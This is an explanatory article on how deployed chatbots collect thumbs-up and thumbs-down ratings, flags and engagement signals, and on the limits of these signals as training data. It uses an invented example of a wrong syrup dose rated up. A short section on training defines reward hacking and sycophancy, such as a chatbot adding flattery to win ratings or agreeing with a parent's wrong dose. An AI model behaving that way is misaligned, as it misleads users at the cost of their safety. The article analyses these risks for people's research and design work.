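# User feedback in deployed chatbots: ratings, reports and engagement signals as training data

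## Kinds of user feedback and what makes a label unpaired

User feedback on a chatbot is any user action that gives evidence about how good the chatbot's answers were. Users may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, report it as harmful, ask for a new one, copy the text into a document, or come back the next day. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The user's message is called the *prompt*, and the model's reply is called the *response*. Companies store prompts and responses with this feedback, and use the logs to compare versions of a model and to train new ones.

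To train on a trace, a developer first turns it into a *label*, a value (often 1 or 0) attached to a response. In ordinary use, a person sees and reacts to only one response to a prompt, so the label is *unpaired*, meaning the log has no second response to the same prompt to compare it with.

### One conversation and the traces it leaves

In an invented example, a parent with a feverish child gives a chatbot the child's weight and the strength printed on a bottle of paracetamol syrup, and asks how many millilitres to give. The chatbot shows its working, answers 12 ml and adds a reminder about spacing the doses. But its calculation uses the strength of a weaker syrup, and the correct dose is 6 ml. The parent writes "thanks, that's really clear", the chatbot replies that it is glad to help, and the parent presses thumbs-up under the dosage answer and closes the app.

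| Trace in the log | Kind of signal | What a developer might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up on the dosage answer | Explicit; binary rating | The user approves of the answer |
| No written comment | Explicit feedback that the user did not give | Very little |
| "Thanks, that's really clear" | Implicit; next message | The user found the answer clear |
| A further message within minutes | Implicit; engagement signal | The answer held the user's interest |
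| No request to regenerate | Implicit; engagement signal | The user did not want another answer |
| No copying of the text | Implicit; engagement signal | Unclear, since 12 ml is easy to remember |
| No report of harm | A flag that the user did not raise | The user noticed nothing dangerous |
| Departure after two messages | Implicit; engagement signal | The user had what they needed, or gave up |
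| Return or no return the next day | Implicit; engagement signal | The user does or does not find the chatbot useful |

Hardly anything here would make a developer suspicious, and the child is about to get a double dose.

*Explicit feedback* is a signal the user gives in order to express a judgement. The most common form is the *binary rating*, which is either a choice between thumbs-up and thumbs-down or a single positive reaction, such as a heart, that the user gives or doesn't give. Some interfaces also collect more detail. In May 2023, pressing either thumb in ChatGPT opened a box for free text with a few checkboxes (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024, *Constraining Participation*). A *flag* is also explicit but more specific, because the user is reporting that a response is harmful, illegal or against the rules, whereas a thumbs-down may mean only that the answer was dull.

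*Implicit feedback* is a judgement inferred from behaviour that had another purpose. The parent's thank-you counts as implicit, although it is a borderline case because its words do express approval. The parent was being polite, and treating that politeness as a verdict requires an inference. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts such remarks into four negative categories and a positive one, which would include the thank-you. Researchers don't all use the term the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the heart reaction in Meta's chatbot "implicit", but it is explicit on the definition above because users press it to show approval.

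An *engagement signal* is a measure of use, such as whether the user replies, regenerates or copies a response, how long the session lasts, or whether the user returns later. It becomes implicit feedback once someone interprets it as a judgement, and that interpretation depends on fairly arbitrary choices. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta trained its social chat models, counts a user as continuing if they send another message within ten minutes of the response. By that rule, the wrong dosage answer counts as a success because the parent wrote back to say thanks, and the chatbot's harmless "glad to help" counts as a failure because the parent then left.

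A lack of feedback does not mean that the user disliked the response. Suppose 1,000 people receive a response, of whom 30 press thumbs-up and 10 press thumbs-down. The *positivity rate*, meaning thumbs-up ratings as a share of all thumbs ratings, is 75%, and it excludes the 960 people who gave no rating. *Response propensity*, the probability that a user leaves feedback given the response and the situation, averages 4% here. It can vary a great deal between kinds of conversation. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that people may copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, however much they liked it.

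### Paired preferences

The standard alternative to user feedback is a comparison by a paid annotator, who sees one prompt with two responses and decides which is better, usually following written guidelines. That decision is a *paired preference*. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes paired from unpaired data by what one row of the dataset contains. A paired row contains a prompt, two responses and a human preference between them, while an unpaired row contains a prompt, one response and the feedback on it, for instance 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down.

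The missing second response matters in the syrup case. An annotator who sees one response with 12 ml and another with 6 ml knows that at least one is wrong and has a reason to check the arithmetic. The parent saw only one number, stated confidently. Annotators can still make mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgements, not ground truth, and that a labeler may reward length, or confidence in a wrong answer.

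Flags and engagement signals also differ from paired preferences. An annotator comparing two dangerous responses can still pick the less dangerous one, and the resulting row doesn't show that both were unacceptable. A flag can record this about a single response. Annotators know they are judging responses, but users who produce engagement signals haven't been asked to judge anything. A parent who closes the app, for example, is probably thinking about their child.

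Both users and paid annotators can supply paired or unpaired labels. Users sometimes compare responses. In the interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu describe, a user who regenerated a response could mark the new one as better, worse or the same, and the handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a ChatGPT screen that offers two completions side by side. Paid annotators often answer questions about a single response. A developer can convert paired labels into unpaired ones. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *KTO*, a paper on training from single labels, by splitting each paired preference into two unpaired examples, one desirable and one undesirable. The reverse conversion would require a second response and a person to judge it.

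### What a single label mixes together

A thumbs-up on an easy question and a thumbs-up on a hard one look the same in the log: both are a 1. As a simplification, suppose that a user's approval $a$ is a sum of three parts,

$$a = b(x) + q(x, y) + m,$$

where $b(x)$ is how easily prompt $x$ earns approval whatever the response, $q(x, y)$ is the merit the user sees in this particular response $y$, and $m$ is the user's mood. A single rating reflects only the total. If the same person in the same mood compares two responses to the same prompt, $b(x)$ and $m$ appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves $q(x, y_1) - q(x, y_2)$. That difference is what a developer wants to know.

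Suppose 90% of people who rate a typical response to "how many millilitres are in a teaspoon?" press thumbs-up, but only 40% do for "which of my two medicines is causing this rash?" A clumsy answer to the teaspoon question gets 85%, and an excellent answer to the rash question gets 60%. A developer who ranks responses by their ratings will put the clumsy answer first, even though it scored 5 percentage points below the usual rate for its prompt and the excellent one scored 20 above. The developer could correct for this by subtracting each prompt's usual rate, but in a live product that rate is mostly unknown. People phrase questions in their own words and attach their own conversation history, so the same prompt seldom occurs twice.

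The same issue arises in the mathematics of training. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's bias as the average score across all responses to it. Training objectives that compare two responses are by construction unaffected when all the scores rise or fall together, but objectives that treat each response separately are affected. Richemond and colleagues use single labels, so they have to estimate a separate quantity for each prompt that would have cancelled in a pair.

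Mood probably does not cancel out of paired comparisons as cleanly as the formula suggests. The usual analysis assumes a stable probability that people prefer one response to the other, and treats disagreement as noise around it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that the rater's state shifts the preference itself. A tired annotator, for example, might favour the shorter response. Still, a paired comparison removes the part of mood that raises or lowers the rater's opinion of both responses equally, which a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down cannot do.

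### Quality, belief and enjoyment

Even if a developer could perfectly remove the effects of the prompt and the user's mood from feedback, what remained would reflect the merit the user sees, which is not the same as the response's actual merit. A favourable signal may mean that the response was good, that the user believed it was good, or that the user enjoyed it.

*Response quality* means how correct, useful and safe a response is for the user, regardless of how much the user liked it at the time. The dosage answer had low quality, but the parent believed it was good and was probably relieved to read it. Quality, belief and enjoyment can also combine in other ways. A person who asks whether a changing mole can wait until after a holiday may accept the advice that it can't and still dislike it. Many people think a correct solution to the Monty Hall puzzle (switch doors, and the chance of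 winning doubles) is false. An amateur novelist can enjoy hearing that a manuscript is ready for publishers while half suspecting that it isn't.

Users' beliefs about an answer match its quality when they can check it. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out within seconds whether it works. Checking is much harder when an answer contains an error but still reads smoothly, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues construct such errors for their experiments. In one, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts is missing its final condition, so the command is still valid and looks natural but deletes every account. A user could easily thank the chatbot and rate the answer up before running it. The rating can also come too early in the medicine case. If the parent discovers the mistake that evening, the thumbs-up stays in the log unless the parent goes back to change it.

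OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct and whether users like them as separate considerations in training. For GPT-5, OpenAI described a router, which chooses the model that handles a query, and said that the router learned from users switching models, preference rates and measured correctness. Engagement is a less direct measure of quality than a rating. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that the company tracks whether people return. By that account, a short visit could be a success or a failure, and a developer can't tell which from the log of that visit alone.

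### How developers use the labels

A *reward model* scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on labels from people, then use its scores to train another model or select its outputs, because people can't read everything a model writes during training. A *user-signal model* is a reward model that predicts whether a user will give a particular signal. Nie and colleagues trained separate models to predict continued conversation, hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs and written comments. If tidy, worked answers tend to get thumbs-ups, a model that predicts thumbs-ups will score the 12 ml response highly. The response's arithmetic mistake will affect the score only to the extent that past users noticed such mistakes.

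In *reinforcement learning*, a language model writes responses to a prompt, the responses receive scores from one or more reward signals, and the training procedure makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. After many repetitions, the model becomes good at whatever the scores measure.

*Reward hacking* is raising a score by exploiting its flaws without improving what it was meant to measure. If answers to worried parents earn more thumbs-ups when they end with "you're doing a wonderful job", reinforcement learning can train the chatbot to add that line everywhere without correcting the wrong doses it gives. *Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, as when a parent suggests a wrong dose of 12 ml and the chatbot agrees. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 for sycophancy, in which it included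 validating doubts and urging impulsive actions as well as flattery. A model can become sycophantic through reward hacking if the score depends on approval and agreeing is an easy way to get it.

Before a release, companies usually run an *A/B test*, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a model. Nie and colleagues typically gave 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one, watched both groups for a week, and reported the percentage difference. If users averaged 40 active days per 100 user-days with the current version and 42 with the new one, the *lift* would be 5%. Random assignment provides, at the group level, some of the comparison that a single label lacks, because both versions get roughly the same mix of easy prompts, hard prompts and users in bad moods. But it doesn't separate the quality of answers from whether users believe or enjoy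 them, so a version that gave wrong doses could still win if its tone were more charming.

### Why developers want this data

User feedback is attractive partly because it comes from the people who use the chatbot. Han and colleagues point out that annotators apply guidelines that researchers wrote, and that their judgements may not match the priorities of everyday users. An annotator can assess the syrup answer for accuracy and tone, but does not have a sick child to treat. Users also ask questions that the designers of an annotation project would not have thought of.

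Ethayarajh and colleagues describe binary labels on single outputs as "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect" than preferences. Richemond and colleagues argue that paid comparisons may also become harder to make as models improve, because telling two strong responses apart takes more effort than telling a strong one from a weak one. A deployed chatbot already produces conversations, and a rating button adds little to its running costs.

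Explicit feedback interrupts users, who have to stop to press a button or write a comment. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) give this disruption as their reason for turning to conversation logs instead in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Wang and colleagues make a similar case for clicks and copies, which a company can record without asking users for anything.

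## Collecting feedback in a deployed assistant

The design of a chatbot's feedback controls affects who is likely to notice them and what users can express with them. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found feedback controls in 32. Companies nearly always asked for negative feedback, and asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail.

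The online marketplace eBay funded that study and employs two of its four authors. After the inspection, 24 eBay staff each scored three products on eleven criteria, such as how easy the controls were to find. Then 13 eBay users imagined that an AI feature had gone wrong and tried to report the problem through a prototype while thinking aloud. This is decent evidence of where people hesitate or misread a screen, but the researchers didn't measure how many people give feedback under each design or whether the resulting labels train a better model.

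### Which controls to show

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* both describe thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on responses. Gemini labels the same buttons "Good response" and "Bad response", according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. After pressing one, a user can select a reason, write a comment or attach the files they uploaded earlier. A menu under the response leads to a separate form for legal complaints, and the help panel has another form for problems with the app as a whole.

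Meta collects feedback on its AI in several ways. Instagram users can tap and hold an AI's message and then choose "Good response" or "Bad response", according to an undated help page. Meta says that customers chatting with a business that uses its AI can type the command /feedback. It also has a form for reporting a source or link that Meta AI used in an answer.

Participants in Frik and colleagues' tests mostly preferred thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the alternatives. A five-star scale had "too many shades of gray" for one participant, and a text link didn't allow a quick vote. A flag beside the thumbs confused some people, who couldn't see how it differed from a thumbs-down.

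Thumbs worked less well for serious problems. When the imagined response was harmful or the problem seemed technical, some participants ignored the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it. Several thought the thumbs were for voting. A developer who collects only thumbs may therefore receive many complaints about dull answers but few about dangerous ones, and could wrongly conclude that dangerous answers are rare. Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs and adding a "Report a problem" option in a menu.

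Some interfaces collect only negative ratings. According to OpenAI, its Playground, where developers try out its models, shows only a thumbs-down button to members of organisations that have enabled feedback sharing. These ratings can help identify failures, but they can't be used to calculate a positivity rate. Button wording also matters, and Frik and colleagues warn that captions such as "Helpful" and "Not helpful" could steer users towards judging usefulness and away from reporting other problems, such as a prejudiced answer.

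### Where to put them

Every participant noticed the thumbs when they were directly below the AI's output. Thumbs on top of an image sometimes blended into it, and the researchers judged controls harder to find when users had to hover over the output, press and hold it, or open a menu. Only people who know about the gesture can use Instagram's tap-and-hold design, for example. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu asked 78 ChatGPT users why they had not given feedback through the interface. The most common answer, from 34.6%, was that they hadn't known they could.

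Position also affects what users think they are rating. Even with a single generated item on the screen, participants in the eBay tests disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to that item or to the whole feature. The log still records a thumbs-up as a rating of one response. The parent in the syrup example might have meant "this dose is right" or "I like this app". A caption such as "Share feedback on image" narrows the meaning a little. Separate thumbs for each part of a long answer would narrow it further, though the eBay staff expected these to confuse people too.

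Several companies had different feedback controls on their websites and in their mobile apps. Some asked for both positive and negative feedback on the web but only negative feedback on phones. If more users of such a product moved to their phones, its positivity rate would fall even if the model had not changed.

### When to ask

A button that is always present lets users choose when to give feedback. A developer can instead interrupt some users with a question, and picking those moments at random gives a better basis for statistical correction. ChatGPT's 2023 interface also asked a question after a user regenerated a response. Of Cooper and Zafiroglu's 526 respondents, 62.9% had answered it at some point, not far below the 76.0% who had used the thumbs buttons. However, people who regenerate a response are usually dissatisfied with the first one, so the question oversamples prompts that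 went badly.

People may also rate an answer before they have tested it, as the parent with the syrup did. ChatGPT users in 2023 could not change their feedback after submitting it. Frik and colleagues recommend letting people withdraw a rating for five to ten seconds and then disabling the thumbs, because participants were unsure what a second press would do. That is long enough to undo an accidental press, but not to help a parent who discovers the wrong dose in the evening. For training data, a clearly labelled "change my rating" option that stays open for days would probably be more useful, provided the log keeps both ratings and their times.

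Users can't rate some conversations. Gemini users must sign in to give feedback, and Google's *Use Gemini Apps* says they can't give it in temporary chats. Owners of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can switch off rating for everyone in their organisation, according to Anthropic's *Managing user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*. Private and workplace conversations are therefore likely to be underrepresented in the ratings.

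### Which reasons to offer after a thumbs-down

A thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong, so many designers follow it with a short list of reasons. *Generative AI feedback*, a guide from Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape design system, recommends opening a dialogue box only after a thumbs-down, with checkboxes or a single choice, plus an optional text field. Gemini's reasons include "Offensive / Unsafe". By May 2024 ChatGPT also showed preset categories.

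A vague complaint can become usable training data if the user gives a reason. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI took feedback on non-factual responses from ChatGPT's interface, added labelled comparisons, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to inventing facts. Thumbs-down ratings without reasons would have mixed the false answers with the slow, rude and badly formatted ones.

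Users and developers sort problems differently. The eBay researchers found options such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal" in existing products, and staff struggled to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". In the prototype, participants took "Unsafe" to mean physical danger. Those who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate", and many doubted that they could recognise a copyright or privacy violation. The researchers therefore merged categories, for instance into "Offensive or biased". This makes the form easier to complete, but a developer who wants examples of bias will have to separate them from insults by other means.

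They suggest listing six to eight reasons, with "Other" at the end, and letting users choose several. If the form accepts only one reason, an answer that was both false and insulting may be logged only as insulting. They also advise moving popular reasons to the top and keeping the categories for harm and bias even if few people use them. They don't discuss that people may pick an option partly because it comes first, so the log should include the order in which each user saw the list.

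About half of the participants thought reasons would be useful after a thumbs-up too, and proposed options such as "accurate and relevant text" and "liked the tone". Such reasons could help show whether a user believed a response or just enjoyed it. They wouldn't show whether the belief was true, since the parent with the syrup could have sincerely ticked "accurate".

### Whether to offer free text

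Only free text lets users describe a problem that the designers didn't foresee, but fewer people use it. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 29.0% of respondents had ever written a comment in ChatGPT's feedback box. About a quarter of those people wrote comments in at least half of their sessions, while just over half of the people who used the thumbs used them that often. Respondents with earlier experience of AI tools were somewhat more likely to write comments, so a developer who reads only the comments will hear disproportionately from enthusiasts.

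Small details of a comment box affect what people write. Some participants in the eBay tests took the caption "Do you have any other feedback?" to mean that the box was only for problems missing from the list above it. A few found a box of two or three lines uninviting. Frik and colleagues advise making it clear that comments are optional, since users who think they must explain may close the form without submitting even a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

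### What to store, and what the click permits

To train on a rating, a developer needs the conversation that led to the response. The turn number identifies which response in the conversation was rated. The model version matters because companies replace models every few months, and old ratings may reflect behavior that a newer model no longer shows. Language is worth storing because feedback habits may vary between groups of users. Cooper and Zafiroglu found a moderate association between respondents' region and whether they wrote comments.

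Companies therefore collect much more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and submitting a rating often overrides a user's earlier decision about training. The table draws on the OpenAI and Anthropic articles above, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (updated October 2026).

| Product, personal accounts | What the company collects with a rating | How long it keeps this | If the user has turned training off |
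|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The entire conversation | No period stated in either article | OpenAI may still train on the conversation |
| Claude | The entire conversation, including custom styles and preferences | Up to 5 years | Anthropic may train on feedback, but its article doesn't address this case directly |
| Gemini | The conversation; if "Keep activity" is off, also other context, including the last 24 hours of chats | Up to 3 years for reviewed feedback | Google may still train on the feedback and the chats it collects with it |

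ConductAtlas, which publishes analyses of companies' terms, reads Anthropic's consumer terms for Claude as permitting training on rated conversations whatever the user's setting. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account, so deleting Gemini activity later does not delete the chats that reviewers have already seen.

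There is less evidence on Meta, and it is older. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (November 2024) reported that Meta could train on messages to its AI, although it excluded deleted conversations from future training. Meta offered an opt-out only in Brazil and Europe, so users elsewhere had no opt-out that a rating could override. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, noted that Facebook's privacy policy now explicitly covers feedback on Meta's AI. For business chats, Meta states that it may use both messages and feedback to improve its AI.

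Work accounts follow different rules, which vary by company. OpenAI does not train on ChatGPT Business or Enterprise conversations by default. Anthropic says that on its commercial products, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can itself count as permission to train. In Gemini Notebook, a research tool that answers from documents the user supplies, Google does not train its foundation models directly on personal users' content unless they give feedback. Google's *What happens when you send feedback* exempts Workspace users even when they give feedback.

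These exceptions affect the training data as well as users' privacy. A participant in the OpenAI forum thread *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?* reported still seeing the thumbs with training switched off. Suppose 1,000 such users each have one conversation, and 20 of them rate a response. OpenAI may train on those 20 conversations but not on the other 980, so the training data can include only the conversations these users rated. A developer has less information for comparing the 20 with the 980 than it would have if these users had left training on.

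Few people are likely to understand this exchange when they press the button. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined closely did not indicate on screen what would happen to the feedback. When there was a notice, it usually appeared after the user had pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and sometimes after the company had received the vote. Many test participants expected their complaint to include the faulty output and the surrounding conversation, and most thought this would help fix the problem. Only two mentioned data that they had not typed in themselves. Most people probably don't expect one press to share 24 hours of their other chats.

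OpenAI limits Playground feedback to the conversation up to the point of the rating. This includes all the context the model had when it wrote the response, so it is enough for training on the label. But it excludes later messages, such as "wait, that's the wrong strength", which would be very useful for interpreting a thumbs-up.

### Minimal or richer controls

Cooper and Zafiroglu also criticise the overall design of ChatGPT's feedback interface. They analyse it in terms of *affordances*, the actions that an object makes easier or harder for particular people. Only people who use the chatbot can comment through the interface. They can easily rate a response, but they can't discuss it with one another there or submit a view as a group. The design therefore favours brief, frequent, individual feedback about performance. Only 11.2% of the 152 respondents who had written comments had received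 a follow-up or update from OpenAI.

Cooper and Zafiroglu also describe how the ways of giving feedback narrowed over time. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it ran a competition for free-form reports about risks and harms, with $500 in credits for winners. Later, the main channel became buttons, which produce data that is easy to process. Cooper and Zafiroglu would rather see sustained discussion of the purpose of these systems, for example in workshops with people in education, healthcare and journalism, including people who don't use chatbots.

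Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives for writing a comment, and Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this to the design of the feedback features. Their survey supports this explanation less well than it supports the finding itself, because they had no second interface to compare with ChatGPT's, and people may write about bugs simply because bugs are what they encounter. They also sought out people who had given feedback, through AI forums and a screened survey panel, so their 76.0% figure doesn't show how many ordinary users use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

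Deliberation and ratings also serve different purposes. A workshop of parents and pharmacists might agree that a chatbot should always ask which strength is printed on the bottle before it gives a dose, a rule that no number of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would establish. But the workshop would not label any of the chatbot's responses from that day, and someone choosing training data needs those labels.

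The main argument for minimal controls is that they collect more feedback from a less selective group of users. Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes a second, and each further step loses people, probably starting with the least committed. The argument for richer controls is that even a large collection of thumbs can be too vague to act on. Frik and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2023) in which models learned best from a combination of feedback types, but they also cite earlier work showing that detailed feedback is hard to obtain and use. They recommend letting users stop at the thumb and making everything after it optional.

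The company must also decide when to record the vote. If it waits until the user presses "Send" on the follow-up form, it loses the votes of everyone who closes the form. If it records everything at the first press, it takes the conversation before the user has seen the privacy notice. One solution would be to count the thumb immediately and attach the conversation only after "Send". The company would get a complete count of votes and a smaller set of conversations for training, and could measure how people who stopped at the thumb differed from those who continued. None of the companies above describes such a system in its help pages, and it would give them less training data than they collect now.

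### An example log record

As far as users' permissions allow, the operator should record every response in enough detail for later analysis, including responses that nobody rated. Without the unrated responses, analysts can't estimate response propensity, the probability that a user gives a rating. The invented record below is for the syrup answer from the previous section and assumes that the parent has left the training setting on.

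| Field | Value | Why a developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Response ID | r-20411 | Connects later events to this response |
| User code | A random code, stored apart from the name | Shows when many ratings come from one person |
| Earlier messages | The parent's question, with the child's weight and the syrup's strength | The response can't be judged without them |
| Response | The working, "12 ml" and the reminder about spacing doses | The text that the label describes |
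| Turn number | 1 of 2 | The thumb belongs to the dosage answer and not to "glad to help" |
| Model version and settings | Version 8.1, standard settings | Keeps ratings of different models apart |
| Test group | Current version | Allows comparison in an A/B test |
| Language and type of request | English; medicine dose | Feedback habits may differ between groups and tasks |
| Controls shown | Both thumbs, below the response, mobile app | Separates "did not rate" from "could not rate" |
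| How the user was asked | Permanent button, no pop-up | Solicited and unsolicited ratings come from different people |
| Rating | Thumbs-up, 70 seconds after the response | The explicit label, and how long the user had to check |
| Rating changes | None so far | Would preserve a correction made that evening |
| Reasons and comment | Not offered after a thumbs-up | An empty field here doesn't mean that the parent declined |
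| Flag | None; report option available in the menu | Shows that the parent could have reported the answer |
| Behaviour | Replied after 40 seconds; no copy; no regeneration | Raw events that a developer can interpret in more than one way |
| Next message | "Thanks, that's really clear" | May support or contradict the rating |
| Return the next day | Not yet known | Different from "did not return" |
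| Permission | Training on; privacy notice version 3; delete after 3 years | Determines who may use the record, for what and until when |
| Independent check | Empty until a reviewer works out the dose | The only field in which the mistake could appear without the parent noticing it |

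## Reading thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is most reliable when the user can see what went right or wrong. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen program, and the chatbot refuses because the question contains the word "kill". The user knows at once that the refusal was silly, so the thumbs-down is good evidence of a fault. Ratings also work well for code that won't run, a reply in the wrong language or a patronising tone. The user is also the best judge of whether a reply felt helpful.

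Ratings miss errors that the user doesn't notice and harm that comes later. A binary rating also doesn't record how bad a response was, so recommending a dangerous dose can get the same label as writing a clumsy sentence. The label doesn't include the reason for the rating either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues could prompt a model to rewrite a faulty response using a simulated user's written complaint, but a thumbs-down alone would have given it no information about what to fix.

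### Errors that users don't notice

People mostly catch mistakes on subjects they already know. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most ChatGPT users said they could generally tell when an answer was wrong, especially if they were familiar with the topic. One relied on whether the wording seemed odd, which doesn't help catch errors in fluent prose.

An experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) shows how little an error can affect a rating. Participants answered questions with help from a chatbot called Theta. They got 67% of the questions right when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong, yet they rated its justifications, and how actionable its responses were, about the same in both cases. They were also slightly more confident in their own answers when Theta was wrong. This was a hard test,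 because the wrong answers may have matched people's intuitions. Theta's errors did affect how often participants asked follow-up questions, so their behaviour reflected a difference that these ratings did not.

People can approve of an answer because of its surface features rather than its quality. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) scored answers over three rounds and tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

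User satisfaction may be a poor measure of whether a chatbot completed the user's task. *GAUGE* (2026) tested this with AI agents that carry out tasks for simulated users. Three people independently rated 150 transcripts and largely agreed about how satisfying each conversation was, but their satisfaction had almost no relation to whether the agent had completed the task. Their ratings of clarity, respect, perceived helpfulness and willingness to return were also weakly related to task completion, with no correlation stronger than 0.17. The raters were reading other people's conversations, whereas a real customer would eventually notice that a refund hadn't arrived, though not by the time they press thumbs-up at the end of the chat.

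### Four thumbs-downs

Each of the four invented users below presses thumbs-down, and each press enters the log as a 0.

| What happened | Why the user pressed thumbs-down | Was the response good? | What a model could learn from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| An office worker asks for a spreadsheet formula and gets one that returns an error | The answer is wrong | No | To avoid this formula, though not which one to give instead |
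| A taxpayer asks whether a return filed two weeks late will escape a penalty, and the chatbot correctly says no | The news is bad | Yes | To give people better news |
| A man asks how to read his ex-partner's messages without her knowing, and the chatbot refuses | He wanted the instructions | Yes | To refuse less often |
| An analyst asks for a summary of a long report and gets an accurate one after 90 seconds | The wait was annoying | Yes, apart from the speed | Nothing useful, or to prefer whatever arrives quickly |

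Only the office worker's label is about a fault in the text. The analyst's label is about a delay, and a chatbot that reasons longer about difficult questions takes longer to answer them. Because a reward model is given only the text, it could learn to give careful answers low scores. Random delays would do little harm, because good and bad summaries alike would get thumbs-downs.

The refusal is more dangerous as training data, because refusals resemble one another. A reward model can easily learn that "I can't help with that" tends to earn a thumbs-down. Reinforcement learning will then make refusals rarer, including those that protect somebody's ex-partner. A developer could discard every rating of a refusal, but that would also discard the fair complaint about the frozen program. Someone has to read the request and compare the refusal with the company's policy to tell fair complaints from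 unfair ones.

A thumbs-down like the taxpayer's, given to a correct but unwelcome answer, is the hardest to identify. The log records response times, and a simple classifier can pick out refusals, but only someone who knows the tax rules can tell a correct answer the user disliked from a wrong one. A menu of reasons may not help much, since a disappointed taxpayer could sincerely tick "inaccurate", so a reviewer has to check the answer itself. If there isn't time to check every answer, questions about money, health and relationships are a sensible place to start, because people who ask them are often hoping for a particular answer.

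The developer should pass the analyst's complaint to whoever works on speed, and leave the taxpayer's and the refused man's ratings out of the examples of bad content. Both conversations may still be worth reading, because the refusal could have included an unnecessary lecture, or the chatbot could have mentioned the penalty but not the option to appeal.

### Two early attempts to learn from ratings

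One of the first large tests of real users' ratings was discouraging. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) studied about 148,000 ratings from eBay, where shoppers could give one to five stars to machine translations of product titles. The ratings covered 69,412 titles translated from English into Spanish. Half of the titles had five stars, so the five-star scale gave little more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would have.

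Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations again, and their scores did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). The task partly explains this, since the experts also barely agreed with one another (0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Most product titles are strings of keywords, and it isn't obvious what a four-star translation of one would look like. Three other experts had the easier job of accepting or rejecting 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings, and they accepted 42.3%. They tended to accept the high ratings and reject the low ones. In one case, shoppers gave one star to a translated list of bean varieties that the experts scored at 4.66. Kreutzer and colleagues could not rule out that shoppers were rating the product, its photograph or the whole transaction.

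The researchers then trained a translation model on the stars and measured the results in BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a reference translation from 0 to 100. The model started at 28.38. Training with the stars as rewards left it at 28.19, and so did the same training with random ratings. When the researchers trained the model to imitate only the five-star translations, the score rose to 34.35, but a random selection of the same size produced 34.16. The model had benefited from seeing product titles, which were missing from its earlier training, and the stars had contributed almost nothing. This control is worth running whenever a model is trained on ratings, because without it the five-star result would have looked like proof that the ratings worked.

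Shoppers' behaviour was more useful than their opinions. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the model for using the shopper's search words. On a separate set of searches, the share of title words that matched the search rose from 46% to 68%, and BLEU reached 34.52. Even here, most of the gain came from training on the titles. A model trained on the same titles without the word-by-word reward reached 63% and a BLEU of 34.39.

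Meta released the chatbot described in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) partly to collect conversations and feedback from the public, and to study how a deployed model can keep learning. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each message and give a reason for a thumbs-down. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues had crowdworkers judge samples of the chatbot's messages as good or bad. Three people judged each message, and the majority decided.

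| User's reaction | Messages | Share of the sample that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| No rating | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "other" | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |

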